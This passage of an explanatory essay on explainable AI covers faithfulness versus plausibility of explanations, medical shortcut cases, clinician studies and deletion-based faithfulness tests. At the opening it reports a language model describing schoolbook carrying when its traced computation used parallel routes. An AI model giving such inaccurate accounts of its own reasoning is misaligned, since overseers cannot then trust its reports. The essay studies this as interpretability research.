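When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But when they traced the model's answer in this longer conversation, they found the same parallel routes as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic separately. A teacher would accept the model's explanation and might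 mistake an accurate description of its method for guesswork.

The researchers also tested whether the last-digit unit affects what the model writes. The unit was active in some academic citations, where the model has to work out a year from a journal's volume number. For volume 36 of one journal, the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the unit with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the unit supplies the last digit. The account is still a simplification. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small part of what the model does.

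Another model uses an even less familiar method. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February. It represents each number by its remainders after division by several other numbers. For 17, these include 1 after division by two, 2 after division by five and 7 after division by ten. The model adds each kind of remainder separately. When the researchers changed the sum inside the model, the month in its answer changed accordingly. They had to make the signals many times stronger than normal to get this effect, and they call their account incomplete.

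### When people are right to object

Unfamiliar patterns can also be shortcuts. In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Many published models had been trained on positive X-rays from one group of sources and negative ones from another, so any feature that identified the source also identified the disease. The team recreated a training set of this kind from 112,120 negative X-rays and 408 others, mostly positive, from publications and websites.

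Their network had an AUC of 0.992 on new X-rays from the same sources but only 0.76 on X-rays from other hospitals, which is about half as far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The researchers then trained it on a second dataset, whose positive and negative cases came from the same region, but the AUC still fell from 0.995 to 0.70 on outside data. Nine other network designs also lost accuracy on outside data.

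Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where a doctor would look. They also highlighted the edges of the X-ray, the shoulders, and the letters that technicians add to mark the patient's left or right side. Since heat maps can be wrong, the researchers checked them by editing the X-rays. When they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 for the negative one rose from about one in a million to roughly even. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had such a large effect. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of an X-ray also raised the odds, and both effects also appeared in a random sample of X-rays.

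In this case, the heat maps correctly highlighted the markers and shoulders as features the network used, and a doctor would have been right to object to the model. The researchers also found signs that the network could learn real changes in the lungs as well as shortcuts, but they concluded that only a minority of its performance came from detecting the disease.

Some of the patterns are harder to classify. Men were more likely than women to be positive in both datasets, and the networks could recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, so the team thinks they probably used sex to make predictions. Because the pattern holds in both datasets, it may have helped the networks even at the other hospitals, and a test on that outside data would not expose it. But it may fail somewhere else, and a doctor who already knows the patient's sex learns nothing from it. In CLP Magazine, DeGrave discusses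 a similar example, a model that infers the disease from a patient's age. He considers such a shortcut "not wrong per se", but objects that doctors would not expect it and could not see the model using it.

The study also shows that a few reasonable-looking explanations can establish little. Several groups had checked their COVID-19 models by publishing heat maps for one to three X-rays, and had reported no shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues also found that removing a known shortcut was not enough. Cropping the X-rays to remove text markers did not improve performance at other hospitals, probably because the network could use other differences between the sources. Training on positive and negative cases from the same hospitals and the same period raised the network's AUC on outside data from 0.70 to 0.80, even with only about a twentieth as many X-rays.

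### True of the records, wrong for the decision

The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia differs from the quirk of the pictures because it correctly described the hospitals' records. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk, reports that the 1990s project team showed the rule to its doctors. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said that the rule was probably true of the data. In his slides, Caruana (2017) attributes the pattern both to intensive care and to people with asthma often seeking care sooner. The doctors could explain the rule because they knew how patients came to be in the records.

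The team rejected the neural networks even though they made better predictions. On one dataset, the best network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, the simple weighted sum that the team chose instead. Logistic regression had learned the same asthma pattern, but Caruana and colleagues explain that anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it. More data of the same kind would not have corrected the pattern. To learn how asthmatics fare without intensive treatment, researchers would have had to withhold it, which would be unethical.

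The rule is valid for predicting how patients fare under the usual care, so Caruana (2022) describes a later version of the model as good for insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained a model on the records of 9,847 pneumonia patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model shows how many different things can make a faithful explanation surprising. It adds up a separate score for each measurement, plus a few scores for pairs of measurements, and a graph displays each score. The graphs are the model itself, so they can't misrepresent it. Several still look odd:

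- Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lower the predicted risk. The researchers suspect that these patients, like asthmatics, receive earlier or more aggressive care, but they recommend investigating before anyone removes the effect.
- The graph for heart rate hardly changes between 40 and 120 beats per minute. It turned out that no patient had a recorded value in that range, because the records used zero for a normal or unmeasured heart rate.
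- Risk rises suddenly at age 67. This may reflect changes in activity, insurance or access to care after retirement.
- Risk appears to fall after age 100, which is probably an accident of having so few patients that old.

An expert who deleted every surprising effect would remove some errors, but might also remove patterns that help to predict who will die.

### One hundred predictions

Suppose people choose between two explanation methods by approving the explanations that make sense to them. The model being explained makes 100 predictions. In 70 of them it relies on patterns that people know, and in the other 30 it relies on valid patterns that people don't know and would reject. Method A always reports the pattern the model used. Method B always names a familiar pattern, which is correct in the first 70 cases and wrong in the other 30.

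| | Explanations people approve | Faithful explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 70 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Method B | 100 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

People prefer B, although A is better. All the explanations they reject from A are faithful, and B's 30 false explanations contain nothing that would show people they are false.

The same reversal occurs with other numbers. If the model relies on familiar patterns in a share p of its predictions, all of A's explanations are faithful but people approve only a share p of them, while people approve all of B's explanations but only a share p are faithful. The less the model resembles a person, the lower p is and the larger B's lead in approval, even though A is the more faithful method.

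Real methods are rarely as extreme as A or B, but the language model that described schoolbook addition behaved like B on that question. The example also assumes that the 30 unfamiliar patterns are valid, which reviewers would not know in practice. If ten of them were shortcuts, like the markers on the COVID-19 X-rays, people would be right to object to the model in those ten cases. A's explanations would still be faithful and would reveal the shortcuts, which B's would hide by giving familiar reasons.

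Approval is sometimes informative. Suppose a third method, C, is faithful for half of the familiar patterns and half of the unfamiliar ones, and otherwise highlights something random that people reject. People would approve only 35 of its explanations and correctly rank it below A and B. Approval can therefore identify an unfaithful method only if its mistakes look strange to people.

### What a surprised reviewer can conclude

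An explanation that surprises a reviewer may be wrong about the model. It may also be correct, because the model relies on a shortcut or on a valid pattern that the reviewer does not know. Surprise is a reason to investigate, but it does not show which of these is true.

How much surprise counts against an explanation depends on how often faithful and unfaithful explanations surprise people. In the constructed example, 30 per cent of method A's faithful explanations surprise people. If another method's faithful explanations were surprising at the same rate, and 60 per cent of its unfaithful ones were, surprise would double the odds that one of its explanations was unfaithful. Method B's unfaithful explanations always sound familiar, so they would never surprise people. Reviewers seldom know these rates, because measuring them requires knowing which explanations are faithful.

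When a model appears to use a surprising pattern, researchers have to check separately whether it does use the pattern and whether the pattern is valid. They can check the first by changing the pattern and observing the output, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers and Lindsey and colleagues did with the last-digit unit. For the second, they need new data from the setting where people will use the model. Even with such data, someone who knows how the data arose has to judge whether the pattern suits the decision, as the doctors did for asthma.

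Some of these questions may remain open. Gichoya and colleagues showed that their networks could predict patients' recorded race at other hospitals, and that several familiar explanations were not enough to account for this, but they could not say what the networks had detected.

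## Why is human evaluation so hard to carry out in healthcare?

Researchers have seldom asked doctors in a systematic way to check explanations of medical models, though doctors seem well suited to the task because they know the subject and will act on the model's output. Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, surveyed the methods then in use and noted for one group after another that no formal study with clinicians had tested them. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still lists insufficient clinical validation among the weaknesses of explanation methods.

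Some of the obstacles are matters of time and money. Others would remain even if a hospital had unlimited specialists.

### Who is able to judge

Lay people could learn from a heat map that a classifier responded to snow, because anyone can recognise snow, but few people without medical training can say whether a shadow on an X-ray supports a diagnosis of pneumonia.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) compared lay people with physicians. They took 30 questions posted on a medical forum and had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 answer each one. Five physicians and ten lay people then rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written each answer.

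The physicians rated ChatGPT's medical accuracy at 4.03 on average, Claude's at 3.65 and Gemini's at 3.49. The lay people rated trustworthiness instead, and scored ChatGPT and Claude almost equally, at 3.98 and 3.91. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. With Gemini, lay people tended to trust the more accurate answers more. The two groups answered different questions, so expertise may not be the only reason their ratings differed.

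The paper presents the physicians' ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but the physicians scored accuracy, logical consistency, completeness, urgency and potential harm. A doctor can judge all of these by reading the answer, but none of them shows how the model arrived at it.

The physicians also disagreed with one another. Afolabi and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their scores are unrelated. It was 0.49 for the average of the five physicians' scores, with a confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.59. The standard formula for averaging raters implies a value of only about 0.16 for a single physician, and a panel of about 21 physicians to reach 0.8, or 14 to 34 given the confidence interval. Afolabi and colleagues attribute the moderate agreement to the questions being subjective, and specialists may agree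 better on more standardised ones.

Panels of that size are rare. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) had three radiologists score the explanations in its chest X-ray experiment. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also used three specialists.

### An illustrative estimate of specialist hours

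The figures in this estimate are assumptions chosen to show the scale of the work. Suppose a team wants specialists to rate 1,000 explanations, with three readers for each and two minutes per reading:

1,000 × 3 × 2 minutes = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours

Two minutes is a reasonable middle value. In a study by Kayser and colleagues, participants took about 43 seconds to judge an X-ray that came with both a heat map and a written explanation, which would reduce the total to 36 hours. Doctors in a simulated intensive-care unit took 5.4 minutes per scenario, which would raise it to 270 hours.

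The team has to repeat the work for every explanation method and every version of the model, because a retrained model may rely on different patterns. Testing five methods on four versions takes 20 rounds, or 2,000 hours, which is about a year of full-time work for one specialist. If the specialists agreed as poorly as Afolabi and colleagues' physicians did, and the team used 21 readers instead of three to compensate, each round would take 700 hours.

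A smaller sample costs less but gives a less precise estimate of plausibility, which is all the ratings measure at any sample size. Rating 100 explanations would take ten hours. If the readers approved of about half, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, compared with 3 points for 1,000 explanations. A company that sells a medical device could afford any of these totals, but researchers who want to compare many methods will find them hard to afford.

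### When medicine has no answer either

Specialists can compare an explanation with the medical reason for an outcome only if somebody knows that reason. Amann, Vetter and colleagues note in *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) that in some cases health professionals may have no agreed ground truth. The networks that recognised race from X-rays are an extreme example, because radiologists had no account of their own to compare with the explanation.

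Treatment decisions are even harder to evaluate. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Intensive-care doctors treat it with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. After decades of research, doses still vary widely between doctors, and there is no clear best choice. Each patient receives only one course of treatment, so nobody sees what another dose would have done. A recovery therefore does not show that the dose was the best one or that the model's recommendation was based on good reasons.

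Outcomes can also arrive too late to be useful. If a model predicts death within five years, the first full results take five years to collect. By then the hospital may have changed its treatments, and the developers may have replaced the model.

Researchers often use expert opinion when the correct answer is unknown. He et al. scored doctors' insulin doses by how far they were from the doses that a panel of three specialists had agreed on. Under this rule, a doctor who chose a better dose than the panel did would appear to have made an error.

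### Experiments that could mislead a doctor

One purpose of an explanation is to help doctors notice when a model is wrong. Testing this requires showing doctors some wrong recommendations, and on a real ward a doctor might follow one. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10 per cent of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In sepsis, following wrong advice could be more dangerous, because too much or too little of a drug can be fatal.

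Researchers use written cases, actors and mannequins instead of real patients. *How Clinicians Perceive Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Technologies in Diagnostic Decision Making* describes simulated patients as a way to keep incorrect algorithms from compromising anyone's care. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, doctors interviewed virtual patients played by a language model. The researchers measured the doctors' diagnoses and their reliance on wrong suggestions because there were no real patients whose health they could follow.

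Simulations leave out much of real practice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) note that the doctors in their study could not watch a patient over several hours or discuss the case with colleagues. In a real hospital, both vary from patient to patient, so an experiment there would be nearly impossible to standardise and would need "prohibitively large sample sizes".

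### What happened when clinicians saw explanations

The largest of these studies is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, which Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) published in the medical journal JAMA. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They diagnosed two cases without help and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

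Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The model's heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice such obvious faults and stop relying on the model.

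The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased models by an estimated 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The study therefore found no clear benefit, though a benefit large enough to undo more than half of the harm remains possible. It was also an online survey of fairly young participants (median age 34).

In the pneumonia example, the heat map seems to have been broadly faithful, since the researchers had trained the model to respond to age and the map highlighted signs of age. The clinicians should have distrusted the model, but some still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. This study suggests that people can see an odd explanation and still fail to act on it, which weakens the case of regulators who had recommended explanations as a protection against model errors.

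Kayser and colleagues compared heat maps with written explanations. Their 85 participants were medical students and doctors who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays for which the AI suggested a finding, such as pneumonia. Twenty of the X-rays came with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The suggestions were right 70 per cent of the time.

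Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the AI was wrong, however, participants who saw only a written explanation were 6.2 per cent less accurate than with a heat map and 7.3 per cent less accurate than with both. When the AI's suggestion was wrong but the medical details in the text were relatively accurate, participants agreed with the AI 10.1 per cent more often than when they had no explanation. They also ranked the written explanations first. On average, they thought the model with heat maps was 17 per cent less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate.

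Kayser and colleagues use "explanation correctness" to mean an explanation's medical accuracy, as scored by the three radiologists, and they explicitly distinguish it from faithfulness. Their text generator learned from real radiology reports and wrote a justification for the classifier's prediction, so the justification did not necessarily reflect how the classifier made that prediction.

The team also considered a simulatability test, the human test that comes closest to measuring faithfulness. They decided it had limited use in radiology, where predictions are nuanced and explanations are complex.

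In the 2023 prescribing study, 86 intensive-care doctors each chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients on a computer. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, the doses an AI system suggested, or the AI's doses with a list of the features that had mattered most. The AI's suggestion alone shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour. Adding an explanation did not increase this influence, as the average shift was 85 millilitres an hour. Because the correct doses were not known, the study could not show whether either shift was an improvement.

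The doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5, and these ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. Several said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues see a paradox, because an AI system is valuable partly for its ability to find patterns that doctors don't notice, but an explanation showing such a pattern is unlikely to persuade a doctor who expects familiar physiology.

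For the 2024 study, 19 intensive-care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses in a room with a mannequin, a monitor and an experimenter who played the nurse. They chose doses, saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation on a screen with four kinds of explanation, and could then change their doses. The doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704. Nearly all of the difference came from looks at the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations in the unsafe scenarios and 75 in the safe ones, but the sample was too small to tell whether that difference was real. As in the earlier study, the doctors' opinions did not match their behaviour well. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but the kinds they rated highly were not the ones they looked at most.

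The researchers invented the AI system and its recommendations for this experiment. This let them control the advice, but there was no model for the explanations to be faithful to.

### Explanations adjusted to please specialists

The insulin study shows a risk of making specialists' approval the goal of an explanation. He and colleagues used a neural network to suggest insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Two common attribution methods ranked past insulin doses as very important to the network and sometimes gave little weight to blood glucose. The team took this conflict with medical knowledge as a sign that the explanation methods needed improvement, but it might also have meant that the network worked in an unexpected way.

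Their own method finds scores for single features and pairs of features by minimising a sum of the form

misfit to the network's outputs + λ × violation of medical rules

The first term makes the explanation follow the network. The second penalises scores that conflict with rules the specialists approved, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a larger λ, the explanation can depart further from the network to satisfy the rules.

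In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had gone down from 6 units to 3 the previous day, and glucose after lunch had gone up. According to the original explanation, this combination lowered the predicted dose. The specialists considered that medically wrong, and the team added a rule that made the explanation show the combination raising the dose. The rule changed the explanation but not the network. If the combination really did lower the network's prediction, the correction replaced a faithful explanation with a false one and hid a possible fault from the doctors.

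The share of items that the specialists scored as having the right feature, direction and size rose from 52.5 to 74.3 per cent. But the specialists judged what should affect an insulin dose, so their scores measure the explanations' plausibility, which *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* had warned against optimising.

He and colleagues then tested the explanations with eight doctors on 40 cases, which contained a total of 1,030 explanation items. Without help, the doctors' doses differed from the specialist panel's by an average of 1.14 units. The difference fell to 1.01 units when they saw the network's suggested dose and to 0.89 when they also saw the explanation. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and the doctors saw the same cases each time, so practice may account for some of it. The doctors' confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and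 then to 8.49 out of 10.

In ten cases, the team secretly replaced the explanations with faulty ones by randomly shuffling the features and their scores. Experts checked that none of the resulting items was plausible by chance. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior doctors. He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence, so the drop does not necessarily mean the doses got much worse.

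This experiment is good evidence that doctors respond to the content of an explanation and not only to its presence. But the faulty explanations were both unfaithful and implausible. To separate the effects of these two flaws, researchers would also need to show doctors explanations that sound sensible but are false, and ones that sound strange but are true.

### What "infeasible" does and does not cover

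Human evaluation in medicine is difficult, but several kinds are feasible. Hundreds of clinicians have taken part in experiments with written cases, and three specialists could rate 1,000 explanations in a few weeks.

Amann and colleagues describe a system in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75 per cent of these cases by themselves. On recorded calls, the system detected more of them, and sooner. But in a randomised trial during live calls, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those without them, because they rarely acted on the alerts adequately. The system gave many false alarms and no explanations, and Amann and colleagues suggest that a lack of trust may explain the dispatchers' response.

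A similar trial could compare alerts with and without explanations, but it might have to be large. Jabbour and colleagues estimated an effect of 2.3 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points, from 457 clinicians. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so a study of the same design would need roughly 2,100 clinicians to distinguish an effect of that size from zero.

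Even a very large trial would measure only whether explanations improve decisions. An explanation can improve decisions without being faithful, as in the imagined system that highlighted punctuation marks when an answer was wrong. Faithful explanations can also be of little help, as with the heat maps that pointed to a patient's age.

"Infeasible" is therefore too strong a word for measuring plausibility or usefulness, where the obstacles are cost, time and ethics. It is accurate for asking clinicians to certify that an explanation is faithful, because they could not determine what the model computed even with more hours and more specialists.

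### Does medicine need explanations at all?

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that a doctor with a single patient often cannot decide whether an explanation makes sense and has to fall back on intuition. It therefore recommends rigorously validating models instead of relying on explanations for individual decisions, though it accepts that explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour. Other critics add that medicine already uses drugs that work for unknown reasons.

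Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) defend explanations in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*. They agree that explanations cannot replace trials, but argue that healthcare does not have to choose between the two. Trials are slow and expensive, often include unrepresentative patients and can quickly become outdated. A model may also lose accuracy when its input data change, or rely on a spurious pattern that happened to hold during the trial. Cinà and colleagues think a model is better compared to an X-ray machine than to a drug. Only trained specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because they need to understand how it can fail.

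They also apply the objection about single patients mostly to images. When a heat map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model has recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. In a patient's records, each feature has a clear meaning, so a doctor who reads that body mass index and glucose determined the output can consider whether that is sensible. This makes the explanation easier to understand, but it does not show that the model used those two features. The insulin network also worked from patient records, and specialists could replace the explanations they disliked because the features had clear meanings.

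On decisions about single patients, the experiments mostly favour Ghassemi and colleagues. Clinicians did not reliably use explanations to catch a model's errors, and written explanations sometimes made them more likely to accept a wrong suggestion. But a trial cannot do everything that explanations are supposed to do. The Copenhagen trial showed that the alerts were not helping, but it could not show which words in a call set off the false alarms. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) states that explanations cannot guarantee that a model has any other desirable quality and that their benefits still need proof in practice, but considers them potentially useful where full testing before use is difficult. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* supports explanations in principle but calls the current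 methods "somewhat unsatisfactory". Amann and colleagues conclude that each system needs its own assessment that considers who will use it and how much time they have.

The case for explanations is stronger for developers, who can follow up a suspicious result with further tests, as the researchers did with the text markers on COVID-19 X-rays. Cinà and colleagues report that developers discard the vast majority of models before any trial because explanation techniques show them to be "clinically implausible". They count this as a benefit because it spares patients and hospitals from trials of bad models. But if developers discard implausible models without checking whether the explanation is faithful and the pattern valid, they will also lose some models that had found something real.

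## Do tests that remove parts of the input measure correctness?

A developer can test a heat map by changing the input and running the model again. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this by hand when they cut the source tag out of a horse picture, and the score for "horse" fell. Automated tests do this over thousands of inputs. A program removes whatever the explanation marks as important, reruns the model and records how much the output changes. Nobody judges whether the explanation looks sensible, so one that names an unfamiliar pattern can score as well as one that names a familiar one.

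### The assumptions underneath

Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers' tests of faithfulness relied on three assumptions:

- The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If so, a method that gives different explanations for two models with identical behaviour is unfaithful. So is an explanation that leads to different decisions from the model's own.
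- The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If so, a heat map that changes a lot when the input and output barely change is unfaithful.
- The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently of the rest. Heat maps need something like this to be faithful, because they give each part a single number.

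All three assumptions can fail. The first fails for two sorting algorithms that return identical lists by different steps. The second would fail if a network detected pneumonia from the lungs in one X-ray and from a text marker in a very similar one. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the third, and note that other researchers have criticised it with good reason.

Tests built on these assumptions can refute a method more easily than they can confirm it. Under the prediction assumption, one pair of similar inputs with very different heat maps is enough to refute a method, but confirming it would mean checking a vast number of inputs, perhaps every possible one. Passing a single test may also mean little, since a method that drew the same heat map over every input would always pass a test of stability. Even a refutation holds only if its assumption does. If the model reasoned differently about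 two similar inputs, a faithful method should explain them differently.

### Two scores and a toy model

Most automated tests of heat maps depend on the linearity assumption. The best-known scores for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, the benchmark that also contains human-marked evidence. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for a text x, and let r be the words that the explanation selects. Then:

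comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score, meaning the model loses confidence without the selected words, and a low sufficiency score, meaning the model keeps its confidence when given only those words. To score a heat map, testers usually select its highest-scoring words at several cut-offs, such as 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the text, and average the results. DeYoung and colleagues offered the two scores as a starting point and called how to measure faithfulness an open question.

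Suppose a film-review classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 if a review contains "brilliant", "moving" or both, and 0.10 if it contains neither. The review is "A brilliant and moving film".

| Words the explanation selects | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "brilliant" | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 |
| "brilliant" and "moving" | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 |
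| "film" | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 |
| Every word | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 |

Selecting only "brilliant" gives a perfect sufficiency score but a comprehensiveness score of zero. Selecting only "film", a word the model ignores, also gives a comprehensiveness score of zero. Both scores for "brilliant" are accurate, because the word is enough to produce the prediction but not necessary, as "moving" would produce it too. Selecting every word gives the best result on both scores but is uninformative, so testers have to limit how many words an explanation may select.

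No heat map can describe this model fully. Removing either word alone changes nothing, so each word should score 0. But removing both lowers the probability by 0.85, so the two scores should add up to 0.85. Shapley values give each word 0.425, which meets only the second requirement.

A third common score, infidelity, is the average squared difference between the sum of the heat map's values for the removed parts and the actual change in the output. Lower is better. If the tester removes only one word at a time, a heat map that gives every word zero gets a perfect score here. The Shapley values score worse, although they at least identify the two words the model uses.

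### Inputs the model has never seen

The toy model gives a sensible answer for any set of words, but a real network may not. Deleting words leaves broken sentences, and covering pixels leaves pictures with grey patches. The network never trained on inputs like these, so its score may fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because important information is missing.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their image classifier was right on 76.7 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was therefore still in the damaged pictures,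 but the original network could not use it.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that unnatural inputs are a problem, but for a different reason. They argue that the cause of the fall is clear for a particular trained model, because the tester replaced some features and the model's prediction changed. They are concerned that the size of the change depends on things that nobody expects an explanation to describe.

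Their example is a network that classifies single words as positive or negative. A tester measures each word's importance by replacing it with the same placeholder symbol and subtracting the network's response to the placeholder from its prediction for the word. Because the network never saw the placeholder in training, that response depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings. Two networks that had learned the same things about words could therefore produce different scores.

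### What should fill the gap?

A tester who removes a pixel from a photograph has to put something in its place. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) examined how the choice of replacement affects two popular tests. The Deletion test replaces pixels in order of their heat map scores, highest first, and a faster fall in the model's output counts as a better result. The Insertion test starts with a picture made entirely of the replacement and restores pixels in the same order, so a faster rise is better.

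The team compared more than 15 attribution methods on the same network, using 11 replacements for the removed parts of the image, including black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. In the Deletion test, the ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement, so a researcher could choose a replacement that favoured a particular method.

The problem occurs even in linear models. Suppose a model computes 2x₁ + x₂, and the input has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Replacing a feature with zero changes the output by 2 for x₁ and by 5 for x₂, so x₂ looks more important. Adding random noise with an average of 0.5 to a feature changes the output by an average of 1 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so x₁ looks more important. Picard and colleagues prove a general version for linear models. Methods that use both the weight and the feature's value, such as integrated gradients, get the best possible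 Deletion score when features are replaced with zero, while methods that report only the weight get it when noise is added. Both kinds of method describe the model accurately, but the first measures how much a feature contributes to the output, and the second measures how sensitive the output is to changes in that feature.

Rankings in the Insertion test were much more stable, but this was because about 80 per cent of the score came from pictures very unlike the training data. The test therefore mostly measured how the network handles such pictures. In the Deletion test, about 80 per cent of the score came from fairly natural pictures.

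A good replacement would remove information and still leave the input looking natural. Picard and colleagues found that existing options achieved one of these at the expense of the other. A plain patch looks empty to a person, but the network confidently predicted a class for most of the replacements even when they filled the whole picture. Software that paints in a realistic background can put back the information that was removed. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the software replaces the snow with more snow, and the test misses what the classifier relies on. The team instead generated a separate picture for each network, designed to keep the network's last internal layer as inactive as possible. This balanced the two goals better than the other options, but the team does not consider the problem solved.

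### Training again on the damaged data

Instead of looking for a better replacement, Hooker and colleagues made the damage familiar to the network. Their test is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heat map for every training and test picture with the original network.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, at several levels from 10 to 90 per cent.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the damaged pictures, and measure their accuracy on damaged test pictures.
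4. Compare the result with what happens after removing random pixels. A good heat map should cause a larger fall in accuracy.

They applied ROAR to three large photo collections. The three basic methods they tested were the gradient, which scores each pixel by how much a tiny change in it would change the output, and two related methods, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation. All three had seemed to work in the older test without retraining, but under ROAR they did no better than randomly chosen pixels or a filter that finds edges without using the network. Two methods that combine scores from many noisy copies of the picture, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better.

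ROAR results are hard to interpret when the input contains redundant information. If a tester removed "brilliant" from every review in the toy example, a new model could learn to use "moving" instead, and accuracy would not fall. The tester could not tell whether the heat map was wrong or the reviews contained a substitute. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore compute a new heat map from the retrained model after each round of removals. A faithful method should then mark "moving" in the second round.

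They tested four attribution methods on eight text datasets with two kinds of network. Their score is 100 per cent if removing the first marked words destroys all the accuracy that the text provides, and zero if the marked words matter no more than random ones. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradients scored 57 per cent for RoBERTa, a transformer, and −14 per cent for an older recurrent network. The negative score means removing the marked words reduced accuracy less than removing random ones. This supports the view that methods can be partly faithful and that their faithfulness varies between models and tasks, so a method that passes on one network still needs testing on others.

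### A retrained model is a different model

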